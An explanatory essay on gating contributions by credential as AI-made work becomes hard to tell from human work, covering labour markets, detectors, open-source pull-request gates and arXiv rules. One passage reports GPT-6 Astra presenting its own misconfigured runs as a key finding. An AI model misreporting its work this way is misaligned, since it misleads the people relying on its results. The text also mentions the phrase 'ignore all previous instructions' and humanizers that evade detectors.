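# Restricting participation to licensed or verified people when machine work cannot be told from human work

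## What a credential can certify when the work itself gives no sign of its author

Restricting participation means deciding who may submit work before anybody looks at it. A journal can ask an established researcher to endorse a first-time author, a software project can take code only from people its members know, and most countries let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. People get in with a credential, which is a token or status that somebody else issues and that certifies a fact about its holder. A licence is a credential, usually from the state, that a person must legally hold to do a certain kind of work or use a certain title.

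AI has given licensing and verification rules a new use. Machines now produce every sort of contribution, meaning anything people submit for others to rely on, such as code, papers, survey answers and comments on proposed regulations. Checking who submitted a contribution becomes attractive when reviewing it properly takes a lot of effort and neither reviewers nor detection tools can reliably tell machine work from human work by examining it. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question, and the second holds better for some readers and texts than for others.

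### Effort as a filter

Before language models, a passable paper or patch took hours to produce. This unintentionally deterred most people with little to offer, so readers could treat signs of care as signs of quality. Economists call this costly signalling. A signal is informative as long as sending it takes more effort, relative to the reward, for a poor candidate than for a good one. If sending it takes almost no effort for anyone, everyone sends it and the reader learns nothing from it.

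Some of the best measurements come from Freelancer.com, an online labour market where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models, workers spent less than two minutes on about 78% of the proposals with usable timing data, including the time to read the job post. A model therefore only had to match two minutes of human attention to disrupt the use of proposals as signals. Among proposals that workers wrote with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to carry a weaker signal.

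That cover-letter tool became available without announcement on 19 April 2023 to workers on certain paid plans, and employers could not see who used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million bids over eight months, scoring each cover letter by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those of the job post. Access to the tool raised the scores, most of all for workers who had previously written generic letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback then fell by 52%, and the correlation with a job offer became negative. Letters written without the tool also lost value, as one would expect when employers cannot tell the two kinds apart and have to discount both.

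Employers turned to the worker's history instead. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, a summary of past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. No policy prompted this shift, which Cui and colleagues note may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the first five months, though these were 2023 tools and the jobs were small.

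The ease of producing work matters much more because reviewing complicated work has not become equally easy. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design job in which the AI model GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to depict was untextured and misshapen, which a reviewer could discover only by looking at both. The Center also built an AI judge to take over the scoring, but concluded that it still needed human judges.

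Suppose reviewing an item takes effort *c* and finding a good one is worth effort *V*. Reading an item that arrives at random is worthwhile only if the share of good items, *p*, is above *c/V*. A large volume of poor machine work lowers *p* without changing *c*. Once *p* falls below *c/V*, the reviewer does best to stop accepting submissions or to find a quick way of sorting them before reading. Maintainers of open-source software, who have begun labelling poor AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project), are looking for such a sorting method, and a credential is one candidate.

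### How well people and software detect machine work

The usual experiment on conversation is a three-party Turing test, in which an interrogator chats by text with a human and a machine at once and then says which is the human. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, in which undergraduates and paid online participants questioned several systems. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. Most interrogators made small talk, but those who said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions" were right more often.

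In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish to be harder for a machine, because models see less of it in training and because spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. They ran 36 games in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and let the model write its own role instructions. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and the model used plenty of it. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect the machine, but the results count against the idea that a small language community is safe.

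Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's own instructions as closely as they could, and only one of their participants mistook the machine for the human. They tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Still, whether people can tell a machine from a human may depend on the rules of the test.

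Untrained readers do about as well as chance when they try to tell finished machine text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, in which accuracy was 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants and only about 55% after training. Professional knowledge of the subject seems to help little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers judged academic excerpts and recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones. In another study it reviews, 45 mental-health clinicians could not tell AI advice from that of experts. However, people who write with language models every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so a venue with such reviewers is better placed than these averages suggest.

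Software does far better than people at telling wholly human text from wholly machine-written text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, in which they flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every unedited text from three recent models. With zero errors in 200, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%, or 150 false accusations in 10,000 human submissions, though it may be much lower. Work of mixed origin is harder to handle. Both detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human", and a venue has to decide how to treat that label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for the "AI" label, but counting "mixed" as AI use and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate roughly tenfold.

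In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report the most useful test for a venue that expects evasion. They took 642 published abstracts, half of them from 2013–15, before language models were in use, and had Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose of each abstract or write a new one from the article. They then ran everything through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewords text to escape detection.

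| Text | Pangram flags | GPTZero flags |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts after AI improved the prose | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstracts of 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The second row is hard to interpret because some of those researchers probably did use AI. The rates also differ greatly by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology, and Karr and colleagues found that long and academic words were associated with higher scores. The last row matters most, because it shows that a researcher who openly has a model polish the English is much more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write the whole text and then runs it through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues did not check whether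 the humanizer preserved the meaning, so evading detection this way may reduce quality.

Detection therefore catches only careless submitters, because one easy extra step defeats it. A venue whose submitters have something to gain can reasonably treat machine prose as indistinguishable from human prose. None of these experiments tested program code.

### Indistinguishable and equally good

The experiments above measured whether readers can tell where a piece of work came from, which is separate from whether the work is any good. To test quality, the research group Epoch AI has been giving models tasks from its own office and grading the models as it would grade staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard for employees.

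An earlier round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The rubric listed the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share of them that the output met. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the token budget (the amount of text the tested models may produce) set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

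The gap can close. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group has partly automated that step. Machine origin is therefore a sign of poor quality only for some tasks, and it can stop being one within months. A venue that bans machine work for its poor quality needs to know whether that sign is still reliable for its task. In an opinion survey, though, a machine's answer is worthless no matter how well it reads.

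### Five facts about a submitter

"Verified" can mean several things, and schemes that sound alike often certify different facts:

- The holder is human. This keeps out accounts with no person behind them.
- The holder has only one account. This is the defence against a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many participants by opening many accounts.
- The holder is a particular named person, whom someone can sue, fine or discipline.
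- The holder is competent, usually on the evidence of an examination, a degree or supervised practice.
- The holder has a good record of earlier contributions.

A credential can certify that its holder is a person, has a legal identity, or has a good record, and someone can easily have some of these without the others. A fraudster with a passport has a legal identity but not a good record. A programmer who uses a pseudonym may have an excellent record but no name that a court could use. Personhood credentials, a recent proposal, would certify that someone is a person and limit how many credentials each person holds, without revealing who the person is.

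The five credentials also bear on quality in different ways. Proof that someone is human is no evidence of skill, so it helps only where machine work is worse. Limiting each person to one account helps indirectly, because a venue can cap submissions or ban an offender, who cannot then easily return under another name. Liability works by deterrence, which requires someone to notice the bad work later and trace the harm to it. An examination shows what a person could do on the day they took it. A record is closest to what a reviewer wants to know, but newcomers have none, and if the earlier contributions were partly machine-made, it describes the person together with their tools. That may be good enough if the person keeps using the same tools with the same care.

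None of the five shows who or what produced a given piece of work. The credential attaches to a person or an account, and the holder can pass on work from any source. This is generally called delegation, where the holder lets another person or an AI agent act under the credential. Someone who knows the holder personally may not be able to tell either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system from ten years of one author's private messages and had friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. These participants picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is within the range of guessing. Twenty rounds about one person prove little, but the result suggests a weakness in vouching schemes, which admit newcomers on the word of someone already trusted, because the voucher may know the person well and still be unable to tell who is typing.

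Predictive value and exclusion errors help in judging any such scheme. Predictive value is how much better credential holders' contributions are than those of others. An exclusion error occurs when the scheme refuses someone it should have admitted.

### An invented example

Suppose a venue receives 1,000 submissions. Machines working on their own wrote 600 of them, of which 5% are good, and humans wrote the other 400, of which 30% are good. The venue is considering admitting only humans, and its check for whether a submitter is human is always right.

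| Situation | Items to review | Good items | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Humans only, sending their own work | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Humans only, who add 800 machine-made items | 1,200 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Open to all, machine work 30% good | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Humans only, machine work 30% good | 400 | 120 | 30% |

In the second row, the rule works as its supporters hope. It doubles the share of good work, though it excludes 30 of the 150 good items, all made by machines. The credential has a predictive value of 25 percentage points. For a reviewer who needs one good item in five to make reading worthwhile (*c/V* = 0.2), only the restricted pool is worth opening.

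Delegation undoes this gain if the admitted humans add 800 machine-made items, of which 5% are good. The share of good items then falls to 13.3%, lower than with no rule. The break-even point is 600 added items, which returns the pool to its original mixture. The comparison assumes that the rule itself drew in the extra items, as it would if operators who had lost their own accounts began working through people who still had theirs. With 800 added items, the pool has 160 good items, up from 150 at the start, but the reviewer has to read 200 more submissions to find them. A cap on submissions per person would limit the damage, but it requires the second fact on the list, one account each, as well as the first.

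If machine work is as good as human work, the ban excludes 180 of the 300 good items, and the share of good items stays at 30%. Knowing that an author is human then doesn't help reviewers predict whether an item is good. They would have less to read, but drawing 400 submissions at random would reduce their reading by the same amount.

Exclusion error is easy to overlook in calculations like these. Suppose the check wrongly turns away one human in ten, each human sends one submission, and the refused submissions are as good on average as the rest. Then 360 of the 400 human submissions remain, and 108 of those are good, so the share of good submissions is still 30%. A venue that tracked only the quality of what it admitted would not notice that it had refused forty people.

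## Open-source software: vouching for contributors and capping their submissions

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. It does not oblige a project to accept or even look at anyone's changes, as Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*. Most projects have let strangers propose changes anyway, usually through pull requests. On GitHub, the main platform for such projects, a contributor needs only an account to copy a project's repository (its code and the history of that code), edit the copy, and ask the maintainers to merge the edits into the original. Automated tests often run first. A maintainer then reads the change, may ask for revisions, and merges it or closes the request.

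This openness was deliberate. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how contributors once had to join a mailing list, learn its customs and format a patch correctly, which kept out many people who had something useful to contribute. Pull requests removed most of that work, and projects began labelling easy tasks "good first issue" to attract beginners. The effort of understanding the code still deterred people, but coding agents have largely removed that too.

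Projects wanted beginners partly because they have traditionally found their next maintainers among them. A beginner who sent several changes and answered reviewers' questions learned how the project worked, and the maintainers learned whether to trust that person with more responsibility. Limiting who may open a pull request therefore also limits who may eventually run the project.

### How Vouch works

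Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for restricting pull requests in February 2026. The documentation of Vouch (2026) describes a small set of scripts that work like this:

1. The project keeps a text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means that the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow.
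2. When someone opens a pull request, a script looks up the author in the file. Bots and collaborators with write access pass automatically.
3. Anyone else is vouched, denounced or unknown. The project chooses what happens to unknown authors. The script can close their requests at once, or it can let them through and stop only the denounced.
4. A collaborator admits someone by writing "vouch" in a comment, and blocks someone by writing "denounce". By default the collaborator needs at least the permission to sort issues, but a project can name its vouchers in a separate list.
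5. A project can read other projects' lists, so that a person whom one project trusts or denounces gets the same treatment in the next.

Hashimoto lets each project set its own criteria, saying "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). At Ghostty, a maintainer must vouch for first-time contributors before they can submit any code. They can then submit as many pull requests as they like without asking again. Anyone can still report problems and join discussions. Ghostty allows AI, but contributors must disclose its use and understand what they submit.

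A vouch certifies that a trusted member considers the newcomer worth hearing. Of the five facts a credential might certify, this is closest to a good record. At Ghostty, however, the newcomer has not yet contributed any code, and the maintainer may have little to judge by except written messages, which a language model can write.

Sharing lists saves newcomers from starting again at every project, but it also spreads mistakes. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a developer writing as rosslazer, describes a program that collects public Vouch files and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically based on that score. People would have a reason to fake a score that gets them into many projects at once, and practitioners already worry about people who build realistic GitHub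 profiles to slip malicious code into software that others depend on. Shared denunciations could also get a beginner who annoys one maintainer blocked from projects that have never seen their work.

### GitHub's own controls

In February 2026 GitHub gave every project two blunter options, turning pull requests off or accepting them only from collaborators. On 17 June it began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a repository at once. A user who reaches the cap must close a pull request, or wait for one to be merged or closed, before opening another. Drafts do not count toward the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

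GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* adds that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's limit. This is sensible, since users cannot raise their limit by handing the work to software.

| Control | A stranger's first request | A known contributor who sends many poor requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vouch, with automatic closing | Closes until someone vouches for the author | No limit until a collaborator denounces them |
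| Collaborators only | Impossible | No limit for collaborators |
| Cap on open requests | Goes to review as before | Limited, unless exempt or holding write access |

The cap is the mildest of these measures for newcomers because it does not depend on who they are. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again", and one from the package manager Homebrew who had trouble with enthusiastic users sending many near-identical changes. GitHub selected these testimonials and published no before-and-after figures with them. It also acknowledges that the cap does not stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of repositories at once.

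### Who sends the poor requests

A cap catches more poor pull requests when a few people send many than when many people send one each. Maintainers often rename or label a request when they think it is slop, meaning low-value, machine-made work. The best available count comes from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), who searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop", "ai spam" or "rejected ai" in the title or label. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, they report 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026, of which 1,786 remained after one researcher removed the false positives.

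These requests came from 1,074 accounts and went to only 76 repositories. The first dates from July 2024, but there were few until the autumn of 2025. The monthly number then rose to 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level. Maintainers merged 11 of the requests. The typical request had one commit and two changed files, the same as the medians in a large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, so a maintainer could not have picked it out by its size.

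About 14% of the authors' pull requests initially disclosed AI use, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that about half of all Ghostty's pull requests carried a disclosure within weeks of the project requiring one. The populations differ, so this comparison does not prove that poor contributors hide their AI use. It does suggest that AI use alone is a bad test for slop, because many ordinary contributors also use it.

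Raskin and colleagues also sorted the reasons that maintainers gave for labelling or closing a request. One request could have several.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 | 73 |
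| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

Only about a quarter of the requests examined, 439, were closed without a reason, although the paper's text says most were. Most of these unexplained closures happened at two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, which together supplied 42% of the sample. Maintainers elsewhere usually gave a reason, and it was more often about the change than about the person. Some requests are closed because of the contributor's profile, and one automated check looks for new accounts and accounts that copied an unusual number of repositories in a day.

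Labels are a weak measure of how common the problem is. The search misses projects that close poor requests silently, use other words, or have already shut out strangers, so 76 repositories is a minimum. Part of the rise may only reflect the spread of the word "slop". Some of the labelled authors may have been inexperienced people who wrote the code themselves. Authors protested on only 4.1% of requests, which is mildly reassuring, although a beginner who feels insulted may leave without protesting.

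The median author had opened one request, the mean was 1.66 and the maximum was 52. A rule allowing each account only one request ever, across all 10,000 repositories, would have stopped at most 712 of the 1,786 requests, or 40%. GitHub's cap is much weaker, because it counts only requests open at the same time in the same repository. Half of the unmerged requests in the sample closed within about six hours, and each closure frees a place for another.

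So the cap can stop one person from sending ten requests overnight, but it can do little about a thousand people who send one each. It may work somewhat better than these numbers imply, since a maintainer who gets ten bad requests from one account may label the first and ban the sender. But the cap applies to accounts, and a person can open a second one. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent this by cryptographically enforcing a limit per person.

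### What a contributor's history predicts

Vouch is based on the idea that known people send better work. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They studied 294 widely used projects with more than 1.2 million pull requests between January 2023 and December 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed, and compared the forecast with the actual figures. They chose 2025 because AI-assisted contributions became routine that year and complaints about them converged.

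Pull requests ran 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers merged fell by about 1% relative to the forecast. Among one-time contributors, who sent exactly one submission to a project, the merged share fell by 18.18%, or nine percentage points, which implies a drop from about half of their requests to about four in ten.

Screening newcomers would have prevented little of this increase. People with more than one submission sent about 497 of the additional weekly requests, and one-time contributors sent about 25. Many of the repeat contributors are probably employees. Kibana, a data-visualisation product of the company Elastic, went from 364 requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the estimated excess for all 294 projects.

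The cause of the lower merge rate is also uncertain. Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects that AI had not touched. Newcomers may have sent worse code, or tired maintainers may have become quicker to reject strangers. Either would produce the same figures. As a check, they ran the model with a fake starting date of January 2024. They found no significant effect for pull requests, as expected, but they did find one for issues (bug reports and feature requests), so the results on issues are less reliable.

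As a rough estimate, the figures imply that in 2025 maintainers merged at least seven in ten requests from recurring contributors, against four in ten from one-time contributors. The gap probably overstates the predictive value of a contributor's record, because recurring contributors include the projects' own staff and maintainers may go easier on names they recognise. A newcomer whose first request fails is also less likely to send a second, and so is more likely to stay in the one-time group.

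Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Vouch, or measured its effect on the quality of contributions, maintainers' workload or the number of newcomers. Automatic closing makes this difficult to measure, because if Vouch closes every request from an unknown author, maintainers never find out how many were good. They could get around this fairly easily by setting Vouch to report each author's status without closing any requests. After a few months of reviewing every request without seeing the status, they could compare the merge rates of vouched and unknown authors.

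### curl removes the reward

Projects can also reduce poor submissions by changing what people gain from submitting, as the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did. For six years it had run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Afroz and colleagues recount that the share of valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in 20 or 30 as AI-generated reports came in. Each report could take hours to check. Security reports also take priority because a real flaw may be urgent, so fabricated ones take time away from all other work.

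curl ended the bounty in January 2026, saying it wanted to "remove the incentives for submitting made up lies" (quoted in Yang, He and Zhou, 2026, *To Ban or not to Ban?*). It did not ban AI, but it tells people to verify a problem and write the report themselves, and it immediately bans anyone who submits a fabricated report.

Unlike requiring a credential, removing the reward still lets an unknown person report a real finding. But honest researchers who did the work partly for the money are no longer paid. Judging whether the trade was a good one would require knowing how the share of valid reports changed afterwards and whether people using AI went on to find real flaws in curl. Both accounts end at the decision, so they don't answer either question.

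The Linux kernel has had a somewhat different problem, duplicate security reports, and its maintainers have moved the AI-generated duplicates off their private security list. A duplicate can be valid, since several people running similar tools may well find the same real flaw. Verifying reporters' identities would not help much, because even if every reporter were honest and competent, the maintainers would still receive the same report many times.

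### What most projects ask for instead

Few projects have gone as far as Ghostty. Yang and colleagues read the AI rules that 67 prominent projects and organisations had in February 2026 and sorted them by main approach. Fourteen aimed to keep out AI-generated material, often because its copyright status is unclear. Forty allowed it on conditions, such as disclosure, evidence of testing, or a human who takes responsibility for the code. The other thirteen applied their ordinary quality standards regardless of the tool used. Yang and colleagues also report that Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once, a rule close to the cap GitHub later introduced.

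A larger collection of policies from later in the year had similar results. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found 281 policies, of which 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code. They also counted 188 measures against slop, 83% of which were closing requests, banning users or forbidding fully autonomous agents. All other measures, including restrictions on new contributors, caps and public denunciation, made up at most 17%.

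Neither study tested whether the rules work, but they indicate that maintainers would mostly rather judge the work, or the person's conduct, than demand a credential in advance. Afroz and colleagues found the same preference when they asked 229 practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automated tests and 71% chose closing requests with obvious warning signs, but only 39% chose verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member. Effort partly explains the difference, since tests already exist but somebody would have to run an endorsement system.

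### Projects that no longer want outside code

A few projects have concluded that even good contributions are not worth reviewing. Robles and German describe five that restrict outside code while their own maintainers use AI agents heavily. OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes code by invitation only, and Ghostty takes it only from vouched contributors. The web browser Ladybird has stopped accepting public pull requests, Symfony Language Tools has disabled pull requests, and Swamp leaves coding to its internal team. All five still welcome bug reports and discussion.

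A maintainer who understands a problem can now direct an AI agent to fix it, often in less time than it would take to review a stranger's fix. This lowers *V*, the value of finding a good contribution, and so raises the threshold *c/V* even if strangers' work is as good as before. A better credential would not reopen these projects to outsiders unless it certified something so valuable that the maintainers wanted the person and not just the patch.

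Users also lose a way to contribute. Someone who needed an unusual feature used to be able to write it and offer the finished code, but now they can only describe the feature and hope the maintainers need it too. Robles and German identified these projects from their rules, and the practice is too new for anyone to know how it affects the software or its community.

### The cost to newcomers

The case for gates is that review time is scarce and often unpaid. Several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout, according to a message that Afroz and colleagues quote from a mailing list for open-source mentors. Beginners also gain little from being free to submit work if nobody has the energy to review it.

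A project that adds a gate also loses very little code in the short run. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. However, this means that nearly half of all contributors might never have bothered to find someone to vouch for them. Some of a project's future maintainers begin as casual contributors, by fixing a typo.

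Vouching may also favor people who resemble existing members, because people tend to know and trust others like themselves, as Robles and German note. Someone who works alone or writes awkward English may wait longer for a vouch than an equally able contributor with the right friends. No study has measured how often open-source gates keep out able contributors, but GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

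A gate's effect on newcomers should be compared with how projects treat them now, and that treatment has already got worse. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how AI had changed their communication, 54 described becoming blunter or doing less teaching. Hashimoto recalled a contributor who left Ghostty's community after harsh feedback on a poor request, and said he would have been more patient ten years earlier. A gate may make maintainers kinder to the people who pass it, as the AutoGPT comment suggests, but nobody has tested this.

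The reviewers in that survey cared more about a newcomer's visible participation in the review than about the reputation on their profile. This suggests a lighter check than requiring a credential. Before reading the code in detail, the maintainer could ask why the change is needed and what else the contributor tried. Afroz and colleagues favour something like this. A beginner who has worked on the problem can answer in a few minutes, while somebody sending requests to fifty projects has to answer fifty times. But an AI agent can answer questions too, and Afroz and colleagues leave open how quickly agents will learn to pass the check.

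Any damage from shutting out newcomers will take years to appear, because contributors take years to become maintainers. A project that stopped accepting new contributors in 2026 could use agents to release more software than before, and its shortage of maintainers might become apparent only when one of the few it has leaves.

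## Research papers: endorsement of authors or checking of results

Unlike a software project, which can stop accepting strangers' code, a preprint server depends entirely on what researchers submit. arXiv, the largest, holds papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields that their authors want to circulate before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is scientific work on a suitable subject, but they do not referee it, so a lot depends on who may submit.

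### How an author gets in

Anyone submitting to an arXiv subject area for the first time needs an endorsement from an established author in that area. The newcomer starts a submission, receives an endorsement request, and forwards it to someone willing to endorse them. An endorser must have written a certain number of arXiv papers in the area, submitted between three months and five years earlier. arXiv sets the number for each field so that most scientists who have been active for a few years should reach it. One endorsement is enough, and it covers the newcomer's later papers in the same area unless arXiv revokes it.

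arXiv asks little of endorsers. They should know the author or look at the paper, check that the subject fits, and refuse people who are unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. They do not have to check that the work is correct.

arXiv used to endorse most people automatically if they had an address at a university or research institute. Since 21 January 2026 an address alone has not been enough. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper, submitted by a co-author, that the person has claimed as their own. A new doctoral student, even at a famous university, therefore has to ask someone for an endorsement. The student can usually ask a supervisor, but a retired engineer may have to write to strangers.

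Those strangers respond in very different ways, so whether a newcomer gets in depends partly on whom they ask. Monperrus, a computer scientist who has received more requests since generative AI arrived, asks for a full draft and a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, then runs an AI review of the draft. Some endorsers refuse every request because they have no time to sort through them.

### Four new rules in a year

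arXiv tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026. The first change, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), was that computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. A review summarises existing research and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can write either without anyone running an experiment. arXiv's explanation, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, was that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles and described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

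The endorsement change followed in January, in response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv had announced one-year bans for authors who plainly had not checked what a language model wrote for them. arXiv requires "incontrovertible" evidence, and CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples citations of papers that do not exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Like detection software, the ban catches careless authors. Research integrity specialists welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

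Submissions kept rising. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own figures:

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | about 40% |

Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in the last of those months. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the two years (Avasthi, 2026).

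On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a "relatively small proportion of authors" was sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's (quoted in Gault (2026)). If he is right, a cap should work better at arXiv than at GitHub, where the typical account behind a request labelled as slop had sent only one. Endorsement could not have solved the problem in that case, because people who submit repeatedly have already met the endorsement requirement.

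The cap applies to whoever uploads the paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it began. October then set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That figure covers only one month, and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without the cap.

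Avasthi objects in principle to letting the speed of moderation set the speed at which science enters the record. Somebody who uses AI and laboratory automation may really get from a question to a result in days, and arXiv now makes that person wait because volunteers are short of time. arXiv partly concedes the point by calling the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

The effect of the endorsement rule on independent researchers is harder to judge, because the evidence consists of complaints. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking arXiv for an accommodation, and being told "we cannot make exceptions". One case cannot show how common wrongful exclusions are. arXiv could estimate this fairly easily from its own records by following up people who began a first submission and never found an endorser. Counting those whose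 papers later appeared in a respectable journal would give a minimum for the number wrongly kept out.

### Does an author's standing predict a good paper?

Readers now have more reason to consider who wrote a paper, because its prose is a weaker sign of its quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints from arXiv and two other servers and inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts. Researchers who seemed to have adopted language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable researchers who had not. Complex writing had previously been associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal, but among papers that seemed to be AI-assisted it was associated with a lower one. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost much of their value as a signal to employers in much the same way.

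Papers written entirely by machines can also get through a light review. For *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada, Lange and colleagues sent three such papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, but the systems have improved a great deal since.

Reviewers treat a name as evidence of quality. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, had reviewers assess a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Everyone read the same paper, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

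In *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found a similar effect at a real computer science conference. Four reviewers assessed each paper, but only two could see the authors' names. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by a factor of 1.63 for papers with a famous author and 1.58 for papers from a top university.

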